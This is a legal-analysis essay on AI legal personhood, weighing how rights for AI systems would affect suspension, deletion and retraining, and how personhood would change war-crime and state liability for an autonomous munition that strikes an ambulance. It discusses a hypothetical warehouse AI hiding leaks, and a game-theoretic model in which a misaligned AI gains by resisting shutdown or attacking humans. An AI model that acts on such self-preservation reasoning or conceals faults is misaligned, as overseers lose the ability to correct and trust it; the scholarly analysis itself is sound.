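Giving an AI system a right to a hearing would not have to delay an engineer who has ten seconds to stop it as pressure rises in an ammonia pipe. American law has long let officials act first in emergencies. In 1908, in a case about 47 barrels of poultry, the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. Police officers also arrest dangerous people before a judge hears their case.

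The constitutional right to due process binds governments, but the engineer is not an official, and Alexander and Simon largely leave aside relations between private parties. If the system were a natural person, a private operator who stopped it might face a claim for something like false imprisonment. The defence of necessity would probably protect her during a real leak, but it might not if the pressure gauge was faulty and she should have noticed. An engineer who knows this may hesitate. A legislature could remove the doubt by giving immunity to anyone who suspends an AI system in good faith.

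Most shutdowns, however, do not happen in emergencies. An owner may switch a system off overnight to save electricity, or permanently because a competitor sells a better one. Human safety would not justify either decision, so the balance that favours the engineer in an emergency might not favour the owner. Owners need no justification today, and a right to liberty would take away that freedom even if every emergency stop remained lawful.

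An abrupt stop may also be less reversible than the argument assumes. If the engineer cuts the power, the weights survive on disk, but the system may lose whatever it held in working memory. Alexander and Simon's right to continuity includes keeping a persistent state, so an abrupt stop would partly infringe it. Requiring systems to save their state every few minutes would keep the loss small.

Their procedure has a different weakness as a form of human control, because an AI system decides whether to suspend another one when there are only seconds to act. This may be the only way to respond in time, and people would decide beforehand what counts as a sign of danger. But a norm that requires a human to be able to intervene would also require a button that lets the engineer suspend the system.

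### A recall of every copy

Suppose a faulty update has reached 100 warehouses and the maker wants to withdraw every copy of the model by suspending them all at once. One hearing is enough if the copies are a single legal person, but if they are 100 persons, whether each is owed its own hearing depends on which line of cases a court follows.

American courts do not require individual hearings when a government applies one general rule to many people. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. Courts have been warier of treating people as a group when their liberty is at stake. In 1900 a federal court struck down a plague quarantine of San Francisco's Chinatown that the city had enforced only against Chinese residents. One resident's illness is weak evidence that the neighbours are ill, but a defect in one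 copy of an AI model's weights is present in every unaltered copy, so suspending the copies as a group would be easier to defend.

Keeping the copies out of service would be harder. A car maker can scrap the cars it recalls, but Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, so the government would have to keep reviewing each case. At each review, it might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. It might even have to fund research into such techniques.

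The burden of review depends on how the law counts copies. If each copy received one hour of review a year, 10,000 copies would occupy five or six boards, each sitting 1,800 hours a year, and a million copies would need more than 550. Reviewing identical copies together would avoid most of this work. Storage looks like a smaller problem, since Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

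The maker could therefore still stop every copy but could no longer permanently delete the model. Alexander and Simon admit that this leaves some risk. A board might restore a system that turned out to be dangerous after all, and a thief who stole the stored weights could run them without a board's approval.

### Retraining that changes the system's goals

Suppose investigators find that the warehouse system had learned to hide small leaks because each report interrupted its work. The owner wants to retrain it to report leaks, rather than switch it off permanently.

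Alexander and Simon compare this to court-ordered psychiatric treatment. They want judges to examine it especially closely and, where feasible, to prefer methods closer to education than to brainwashing. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed a prison to give antipsychotic drugs to a dangerous inmate against his will, if the treatment was in his medical interest. The warehouse case differs because the owner would be retraining the system for the neighbours' sake, and a preference for uninterrupted work is not obviously an illness.

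International human rights law is stricter, because under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may not suspend the right to freedom of thought even in a public emergency. Alexander and Simon include this right in their list of fundamental rights. If AI persons had it too, a state would find it harder to justify changing a system's goals than switching it off.

Saving the old version before retraining would make the change reversible. But if the retrained system is a new person, the owner has still suspended the old one indefinitely to make room for it, and if it is the same person, she has altered its mind without its consent. Alexander and Simon's right to continuity also covers a unified identity with "integrity and autonomy", which seems to weigh against retraining in both cases.

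The owner would lose control even though the off-switch still worked. An owner who may suspend the system but not correct it must either accept hidden leaks or run the warehouse without the AI. In civilian texts, human oversight includes correction, so a full set of natural-person rights would conflict with oversight more clearly over correction than over emergency stops.

### Outside the United States

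Alexander and Simon chose American law because many leading AI developers are incorporated in the United States. The basic idea of a reversible suspension should carry over to Europe, where courts routinely ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

The detailed rules on detaining people apply less well to AI. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to confine a sex offender after his sentence because of what he might do in future. The European Convention on Human Rights permits detention only on listed grounds, which include infectious disease and unsound mind but not dangerousness in general. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden for isolating a man with HIV without first trying less severe measures. European legislators who gave AI systems a right to liberty would therefore need to add a new ground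 for suspending them, or specify that suspension does not count as detention.

Deleting an AI with legal personality would be harder to defend in Europe than in the United States. Most European states have agreed to abolish the death penalty in all circumstances, so their courts could not sentence such an AI to deletion if the law treated deletion as equivalent to execution.

In a country without independent courts, an AI system's rights would hardly restrain the government. The government might still use those rights as an excuse for not switching off a system that endangered other states, unless a treaty required it to be able to deactivate AI systems. Such a duty would be compatible with Alexander and Simon's proposal, which requires every AI person to have an off-switch. A duty to destroy or correct dangerous systems would be harder to reconcile with the proposal.

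### Rights to trade as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a different set of rights. These would let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system that plans ahead and whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner may lawfully delete or retrain it at any time, so the system has a reason to resist. People who expect resistance have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone, with numbers representing how well each side does.

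| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The AI scores more by attacking, whatever the humans do. If the humans attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 in peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, which are powers that norms on human control are meant to preserve.

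Salib and Goldstein do not think a right against shutdown would solve the problem. Such a right might raise what the AI gets by obeying from 0 to 1,500, leaving humans with 3,500. Both sides would then accept the arrangement, since the AI would get only 1,000 from fighting and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could satisfy both sides, because giving the AI the more than 1,000 it needs to obey would leave humans with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would have to give something up to keep it and could change the law later.

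Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, perhaps in computing power for the AI and a new vaccine for people. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. The AI then has a reason to keep people alive and trading, and people have a reason to keep the AI running.

This result requires both sides to expect a very long relationship. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower value of gains that come later, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But discounting can also make attack the better choice. If there is a one in a thousand chance that trade will end after each exchange, each side's expected total is only 3,000, less than it would gain from a surprise attack. Bigger exchanges would reverse this, and the numbers are only illustrative. Peace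 also depends on trust, because even with trade, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack.

The main objection is that rights to trade would make AI systems rich, and a rich system could buy what it needs to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI's ability to win a conflict matters less than whether it would gain more from winning than from continued trade. They would also let the law withdraw an AI's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. That condition helps only while people can enforce it against a wealthy and capable system, and if the objection is right, they would lose that power. Salib and Goldstein also concede that their scheme would do little good once humans had nothing worth buying.

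Salib and Goldstein disagree with Alexander and Simon about which rights would make an AI system more willing to accept being switched off. Alexander and Simon think a guarantee against deletion would make suspension tolerable to the system. Salib and Goldstein's worry about broken promises applies less to this guarantee than to a right to keep running, because storing a file costs people little. But the guarantee may be of little use to the system. If it cares about running warehouses, for example, safe storage doesn't help it unless somebody eventually switches it back on.

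### Which rights conflict with a duty to deactivate

Rights to contract and own property can have a similar effect to a right against being switched off. An AI system that owns its servers can treat an engineer who comes to shut them down as a trespasser, though it could not keep her out if it owned only money. If the system has promised a customer five years of service, stopping it may lead to a claim for damages, although courts seldom force anyone to keep performing a contract of that kind.

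The right to sue for harm overlaps most with protection from shutdown. Salib and Goldstein include it because an AI would experience people's offers as threats if they could destroy it at will. In its mildest form, the right would require compensation for wrongful destruction. It would become a right to keep running if courts could also forbid a shutdown in advance.

| Right of the AI system | Can people still switch it off? | Conflict with a duty to be able to deactivate it |
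|---|---|---|
| To make contracts and own money | Yes, though customers may claim damages | No |
| To own the servers it runs on | Only with its consent or a legal power of entry | Yes, unless the law reserves access |
| To damages for wrongful shutdown | Yes, at a price | No, but operators may hesitate |
| To a hearing after suspension | Yes | No |
| To a hearing before suspension | Not quickly | Yes, in emergencies |
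| Not to be deleted | Yes, if they preserve it | No, but it conflicts with a duty to destroy |
| Not to have its goals changed | Yes | No, but it conflicts with a duty to correct |
| Not to be switched off | No | Yes |

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some other rights that people have, including comprehensive privacy and the freedom to copy or improve themselves. Privacy could keep an engineer from finding out that she needed to use the off-switch, even if the switch still worked. A right to copy itself could let a system spread to more places than anyone could reach in time.

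### Requiring control by natural persons

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that the law require natural persons to control AI systems. As in the EU's AI Act, the word "natural" means that the controller can't be another AI system or a company run by an AI. They also want a register of AI systems, and decisions that people can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability.

Delaware's draft puts a legal entity rather than a human directly above the AI manager, so whether it meets the requirement of human control depends on how strictly that requirement is read. If control through a chain of companies counts, the humans at the end of the chain might satisfy the requirement without knowing what the AI is doing. If a natural person must have direct power over the system, Delaware would have to change its draft. Under either reading, the law would need to limit how many systems one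 person may control.

The requirement is narrower than Hoel and Aguirre's case against AI rights. An electronic person that existed only to pay damages could still be fully under a natural person's control, and so could an AI system that owned a bank account. A legislature could so adopt the requirement without accepting Hoel and Aguirre's view that almost any right leads to disempowerment.

They also recommend building "qualiaphobic" AI, neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying rights to AI systems would be morally consistent. This would address the concern that controlling a conscious system wrongs it, but not Salib and Goldstein's argument, which is about how a system pursues its goals, whether or not it feels anything.

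A legislature that wanted to grant AI systems some rights could provide in the same statute that no right of an AI system prevents a natural person from suspending it. This clause would protect the engineer at the warehouse and still let the system own money, sign contracts and seek damages later. It would not allow the owner to retrain the system, so the legislature would have to address correction separately.

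## An AI legal person under the law of armed conflict

A legislature can decide whether people may switch off an AI system that has legal rights, because it can change its own property and company law. It has much less freedom with the law of armed conflict, because treaties and custom determine who is guilty of a war crime and which state is responsible for it, and no country can rewrite them alone. If a statute made an AI system a legal person, the system would have to fit into rules that other states also apply.

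Suppose an army uses a software system to guide its munitions. Each munition circles over an area, looks for enemy vehicles and attacks them without any further human decision. During a war between two states, a captain tells the system to destroy armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road over the next two hours. The system mistakes an ambulance with a red cross on its roof for a troop carrier, and the strike kills the driver, a nurse and two civilian patients. In tests, the system had made this mistake about once in every 200 encounters with an ambulance. The captain's colonel had received the test report but had not passed it on.

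International humanitarian law protects ambulances. Intentionally directing an attack against one that displays the emblem is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). In the example below, the court is assumed to have jurisdiction over the war, and only the AI system's legal status changes. The system is first a weapon, then a juridical person that belongs to a contractor, and finally a recognised member of the armed forces. The legal person would be the software, not a munition, because a munition does not survive its own attack.

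### The system as a weapon

Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction over natural persons only, so a prosecutor would start with the captain. Under Article 30, she is normally guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Spadaro notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) that the court's judges have read this awareness test as requiring virtual certainty. The captain expected the system to attack armoured vehicles, and Article 32 excludes guilt when a mistake of fact negates the required intent. If she had sent the munition to hit the ambulance, she would be as guilty as if she had fired on it with a rifle.

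The test report would probably not change this at the ICC, even if she had read it. If ten ambulances use the road during her mission, the system has about a 5% chance of hitting at least one, which is a risk but not a virtual certainty. Over 100 such missions, the chance rises above 99%. A colonel who orders the whole campaign therefore knows that the system will almost certainly hit an ambulance, although no captain knows this about her own mission. A prosecutor would still have to show that the colonel directed attacks against ambulances. Commanders in any long war can be nearly certain that some attack will go wrong, and that knowledge alone does not make them war criminals.

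A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a lower standard. It covers "wilful" attacks on civilians, which include reckless ones under the Red Cross's commentary, cited by Spadaro. A national court that followed this interpretation might convict an officer who knew about the defect and launched the munition anyway, but not a captain who had never seen the report.

The colonel knew about the defect, and a prosecutor might try to hold him liable through command responsibility. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress them or to refer them for investigation. But this applies only if someone under his command committed a crime. The captain did not, and a weapon is not one of the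 colonel's forces, so the colonel is not liable either.

Spadaro accepts this result for a first malfunction. After that, everyone is on notice, and the colonel may have to withdraw the system until engineers correct it. If he does not and a later operator uses it with the required intent, he is liable for failing to stop her. This is of limited help, because an operator who knows that a defect appears once in 200 encounters still does not know that she will hit an ambulance today.

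Human mistakes leave a similar accountability gap. In 2015 an American aircrew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses a comparison with human mistakes to argue that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which replies to him.

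A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, applies the two conditions to AI in war: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Both conditions come from articles that mostly reflect customary law, written by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state. The army is such an organ, and launching the munition is the captain's act, just as firing a shell would be, so the launch is also the state's act. Under Article 7, it would remain the state's act even if she had disobeyed orders.

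Some writers doubt that attribution is this simple. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that it is difficult to attribute a system's unpredictable actions to a state. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, calls the subject relatively underexplored. According to Rohit Gupta in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), she attributes most uses of military AI to the state through the commander's decision to deploy the system, but makes an exception for the acts of a fully autonomous system that exceeds its mandate. Gupta objects that this exception depends on causation, which is not the basis of state responsibility. He reports that Paola Gaeta would treat the decision to deploy as sufficient even then. Gaeta's view fits better with how the law treats other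 weapons, since an army is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place.

Establishing a breach is harder. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on attacking ambulances if its soldiers honestly and reasonably mistook one for a military vehicle. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues that a machine cannot make a mistake in this sense. The excuse depends on what a reasonable commander could have believed after taking all feasible precautions, and a machine has no such judgement. The colonel's silence about the report is a firmer basis for a claim. Spadaro points out that a state can be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, even though that failure is not an international crime.

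The state might plead force majeure, meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control. Article 23 rules out this plea if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state assumed the risk. The plea would be very unlikely to succeed if the state's army already had a report of the defect on file when it fielded the system.

The state would then owe reparation, normally to the other state and not directly to the families. State immunity would usually stop the families from suing in their own country. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes. Suing the manufacturer may not help either. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, an American court dismissed relatives' claims against the government and the makers of the ship's weapon system. The United States paid the families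 $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

### The system as a contractor's juridical person

Now suppose a country outside the war has made the system a juridical person. A contractor there owns it, much as a parent company owns a subsidiary, and the army buys its services. The captain gives it the same task on the same road.

The ICC could not try the system or the contractor, since neither is a natural person. France proposed in 1998 that the court be able to try juridical persons, but the states negotiating the Rome Statute did not agree. The judges at Nuremberg had already written in 1946 that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

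The captain's criminal liability would hardly change. Article 25 covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. She would be guilty if she wanted the system to destroy the ambulance and innocent if she made an honest mistake, whether the system counted as a person or a weapon. The contractor's managers could be guilty of assisting a crime, but Article 25 requires them to have acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which is hard to prove if their motive was payment.

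Some national courts can try companies. In 2018, French judges charged the cement maker Lafarge with complicity in crimes against humanity in Syria. Spadaro describes an American doctrine under which a company is guilty of crimes that its agents commit on its behalf, for its benefit and within their authority. German criminal law requires personal blame, so it excludes both companies and machines. Even the American doctrine would be hard to apply to an AI legal person, because it treats an employee's intent as the company's, and a legal person that consists only of software has no employees. Punishment would also achieve much less. Taking away a company's licence hurts its managers and investors, but in Spadaro's view, reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the usual aims of punishment.

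### Whether personality adds a step of proof

If the captain launches a weapon, a claimant need only prove that an officer of the army launched it. If she hires a separate legal person to do so, the claimant must also connect that person's act to the state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles, the act counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct".

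The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for its own support of the contras, but refused to attribute all of their conduct to it. General dependence and support were not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' violations; it would have needed effective control of the operations in which they were committed. In the *Tadić* case, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by helping to plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as financing and equipping it. The International Law Commission observed that the tribunal had been deciding a different question, and the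 International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for state responsibility in 2007.

The army would probably have effective control over the strike on the ambulance, because the captain chose the road, the time and the type of target, and the system attacked while carrying out that task. Proving this control would take a claimant some extra effort but should not defeat the claim.

The result could be different if the system calculated that enemy troops would retreat to the next town, left the road, and hit an ambulance there. The state could argue that the system had gone beyond its instructions and escaped its control. Article 7 makes a state responsible for conduct that exceeds authority, but it applies only to state organs and those who exercise governmental authority, not to someone whose only link to the state is Article 8. The state cannot make this argument about a weapon, because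 firing a shell is the captain's act even if the shell lands in the next town. Personality would therefore give the state a defence it does not have now.

Articles 4 and 5 leave a state little room to avoid responsibility this way. Article 5 covers a person or entity that the law of the state empowers to exercise governmental authority, and using force against an enemy is a clear example of such authority. If the army hired the system under a statute that lets contractors carry out attacks, Article 5 would apply, and the state would be responsible under Article 7 for the strike in the next town. The state might reply that a contract alone does not amount to empowerment by law. Article 4 could then apply, because an entity that depends completely on the state can count as a state organ even without that official status. A system that ran on army computers and received every target area from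 army officers might meet that test.

The state also remains responsible for what its own officers did, as the United States was for its support of the contras. The colonel withheld the test report and the captain gave the task to a system she had not checked, and these are failures whether or not the system is a legal person.

Legal personality for AI would let a government try to distance itself from its attacks by using a machine, as it can already try to do by hiring human contractors. In the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding text on private military companies, 17 states agreed that hiring such a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's acts, but that the state is responsible if it empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, or instructs or controls its conduct.

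The defence would be most useful when the contract is vague and long. Suppose the army paid the system to keep a province free of enemy vehicles for a year and let it decide how. If no statute empowered the system and it ran on the contractor's own computers, it would resemble the contras, whom the United States supported without directing each operation. If the army had instead bought the same system as a weapon, it would be responsible for every strike during the year. The army would have little meaningful human control in either case, but if the system were a separate legal person, the army might also avoid responsibility for the loss of control.

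Gupta raises a more basic difficulty by reading the Commission's articles as concerned only with human conduct, so that words such as "organ" and "entity" always refer to the people behind an act. On that reading, only the decision to use an AI legal person could be attributed to a state, not the AI's own act. Jaemin Lee, whom Gupta criticises, thinks those words could include AI systems. The text partly supports Lee, since an "entity" can be a company, but the Commission surely assumed that companies act through people. A claimant would be safest relying on the captain's decision, which is attributable on either reading.

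Gupta falls back on states' duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states. The contractor's home country might be responsible if it had registered the system without any rules on its use. But this duty requires only reasonable efforts, and Gupta concedes that a state could argue nobody could have foreseen what the software would do.

The families might do better against a contractor than against a state, because a private company has no state immunity of its own. In November 2024 an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison. They had sued in 2008, and in 2009 another American court threw out similar claims. But if the families won against the AI system, a liability shield could leave them as poorly compensated as victims of a civilian accident.

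### Fighters or means of warfare

In the remaining version, the army's state passes a statute that makes the system a legal person and enrols it in the armed forces under the colonel's command. This case is hypothetical, but some scholars already describe autonomous weapons as more than weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* (Akkus, 2020) argues that systems without meaningful human control are not strictly weapons and uses the term "robot combatants". *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) describes autonomous weapons as acting as both weapons and fighters, because they select and attack targets without human intervention.

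Neither Akkus nor Hughes concludes that an autonomous weapon should answer for itself. Akkus finds it impracticable to apply command responsibility to such systems and would require human input for selecting a target and deciding to attack. Hughes treats an autonomous weapon as a legal agent of the people who control it, each of whom answers for their own decisions. Politicians decide to fight with it, reviewers approve it for certain situations, developers determine how it recognises targets, and commanders or operators set its tasks. Hughes rejects a proposal to treat these people as a single responsible unit because that would amount to "quasi-legal personhood" and shield individual wrongdoers.

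Other scholars insist that autonomous weapons are only means of warfare. Marco Sassòli, whom Spadaro quotes, writes that weapons and human beings differ in kind, not degree, and that only human combatants have legal obligations. Tim McFarland finds no legally relevant difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons in their physical properties or functions. Kgomosotho calls autonomous weapons tools and warns that even the phrase "AI decision-making" suggests that a machine can take over duties that the law gives to people. Spadaro also cites a study in which Dutch defence ministry staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. That may explain why the comparison with soldiers appeals to people, but it does not change the weapon's legal status.

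The label would matter if an enemy captured the system. Members of the armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, are combatants, who may take part in fighting and become prisoners of war if captured. Today an enemy that captured the system could keep it, take it apart or reprogram it, as it could any other weapon. If the system were a prisoner of war, the enemy would have to treat it humanely and release it after the war. States wrote these rules for human beings, and an enemy would have no reason to accept that another country's statute had extended them to software.

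Enlisting an AI system might also remove a safeguard, because the 1977 protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons does not cover recruits. A government could claim that its enlisted system needed training, not a review. The claim should fail, because the rule also covers any new "means or method of warfare", but it shows the risk of describing the system as a fighter. Akkus and Hughes are right that the machine does some of a fighter's work, but Sassòli and McFarland describe the present law more accurately, because doing that work does not make the machine someone whom the law can command or punish.

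### Treating the system as a subordinate

A court might still be able to convict the colonel if the law treated the system as one of his subordinates. Command responsibility applies to a military commander who should have known about a subordinate's crime, and the colonel had a report that warned him. The only missing element is a subordinate who committed the crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose treating the weapon as the subordinate. One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant's isolated network. They argue that commanders direct, supervise and correct autonomous weapons through an organised system of command, as they do with soldiers, but by technical means. A soldier also makes independent decisions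 but remains a subordinate. The argument would apply equally well to a munition.

They have two answers to the objection that a machine cannot commit a crime. The first is that a machine might meet the Rome Statute's definitions of intent and knowledge, because it can detect a circumstance and predict the consequences of an attack. The second, which they prefer, is that a subordinate's wrongful act is enough to make the commander liable, even if the subordinate had no guilty mind. If a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians, he may escape punishment, but they argue that a commander who could have stopped him is still liable. On their view, the law punishes the commander for neglecting his own duty, not for the subordinate's crime. For a machine, that duty would include correcting a defect or withdrawing the weapon until the defect is fixed, and the colonel did neither.

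Buchan and Tsagourias do not require the weapon to be a legal person, and they accept that it cannot be criminally responsible because it is not a moral agent. If their argument is correct, a court could already convict the colonel when the system is only a weapon, and enlisting the system would add nothing. Legal personality would make a difference only if it resolved an objection that their argument cannot.

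Spadaro rejects almost every step of the argument. She holds that command responsibility concerns a relationship between human beings. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, ICC judges listed signs of effective control, including the power to promote and discipline members of the forces. A commander can withdraw or redirect a machine, as he can any weapon, but he cannot punish it or refer it to the courts, as Article 28 may require him to do with a subordinate. Kgomosotho adds that commanders must make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations, and that a machine does not understand such obligations.

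Spadaro's most serious objection is that a machine can never form a guilty mind. She argues that command responsibility requires a complete crime, including the mental element, and that a soldier who lacks this element because of an impairment is an exception. Article 22 of the Rome Statute supports her caution, because it forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The article covers the definitions of crimes, not the liability of commanders, but judges would probably be just as careful about calling a munition part of a commander's "forces".

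Another objection, which Spadaro quotes from Rebecca Crootof, is that it is unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon they can neither predict nor punish. The objection is weaker for this colonel because he had a warning, but many commanders would not have one. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack technical expertise. Mako writes that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but later in the same article that it provides a key way to hold commanders accountable for them.

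Legal personality would answer only some of these objections. A statute could put the system under the colonel's authority and let him suspend it as a punishment or refer it to a military court. But it could not give the system a guilty mind by declaring that it had one, and one country's statute could not change the meaning of "forces" or "crimes" in the Rome Statute. Spadaro accepts that autonomous weapons may one day acquire legal personality. She also discusses proposals to extend command responsibility through an amendment or a new treaty, but doubts that this would be necessary or useful. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible, because that person's commander could then also be liable.

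Enlistment might allow a case against the colonel, but it might also help others, such as the captain, avoid punishment. Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that if the law likens the system to a rogue soldier, the person who deployed it is directly liable for a serious violation only if she ordered or otherwise directly contributed to the violation. If the captain had read the test report and launched the munition anyway, a national court that punishes recklessness could treat the launch of a faulty weapon as her own attack on the ambulance. If the system were a soldier, she could reply that she had ordered a lawful patrol and that somebody else had attacked the ambulance.

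Many armies could punish the colonel more simply, for neglecting his duties, without proving that anyone committed a war crime. The penalty is usually lighter, and the decision to prosecute rests with his own side, which may prefer not to. But this approach does not require the state to treat the munition as a soldier.

### Attribution after enlistment

Enlisting the system would make it easier to hold the state responsible. Under Article 4, a state organ includes any person or entity with that status under the state's own law. If the statute enrolled the system in the army, its attacks would be acts of the state, and Article 7 would cover the strike on the ambulance in the next town. A claimant would not have to prove effective control. The state also could not call the strike an accident beyond its control, just as it could not if one of its soldiers had fired. It could still argue that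 the system had made a reasonable mistake, and a court would then have to decide whether software can hold a reasonable belief.

Magdalena Pacholska proposes something similar in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022). If armies ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, she suggests it might be fairer to treat them as agents of the state, similar to its organs. Gupta notes that this is a proposal for future law and says it lacks a basis in the existing rules. The proposal does show that a machine can have a recognised status without reducing anyone's responsibility. A state could adopt the idea for its own forces without giving the system any rights or property.

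The state would also pay any compensation. An enlisted system would probably own nothing, and foreign courts would probably give it the same immunity as the rest of the army. The families would still depend on their government to bring a claim or negotiate a settlement, as they did when the system was a weapon.

| | Weapon | Contractor's juridical person | Member of the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
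| Can the ICC try the system? | No | No | No |
| Is the captain guilty? | Only if she had the required intent and knowledge | The same | The same at the ICC; a national case based on recklessness may be harder |
| Is the colonel guilty through command responsibility? | No, unless a human subordinate committed a crime or the court accepts a weapon as a subordinate | The same | The same, though the system looks more like a subordinate |
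| How is the strike attributable to the state? | As the captain's act | Through instructions, control or delegated authority, or as the act of an organ | As the act of an organ |
| Who pays? | The state, if it breached its obligations | The state on the same condition; perhaps the system or the contractor | The state, if it breached its obligations |

Negotiators could remove the one defence that personality creates without deciding what AI systems are. A 1907 treaty makes states responsible for all acts by persons who form part of their armed forces, and the 1977 protocol repeats the rule. A protocol on autonomous weapons could extend the rule to every attack by a system that a state's forces use, regardless of who owns the system or its status under national law. The state would then be responsible for an attack on an ambulance even if the system that carried it out was a juridical person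 belonging to a foreign contractor.
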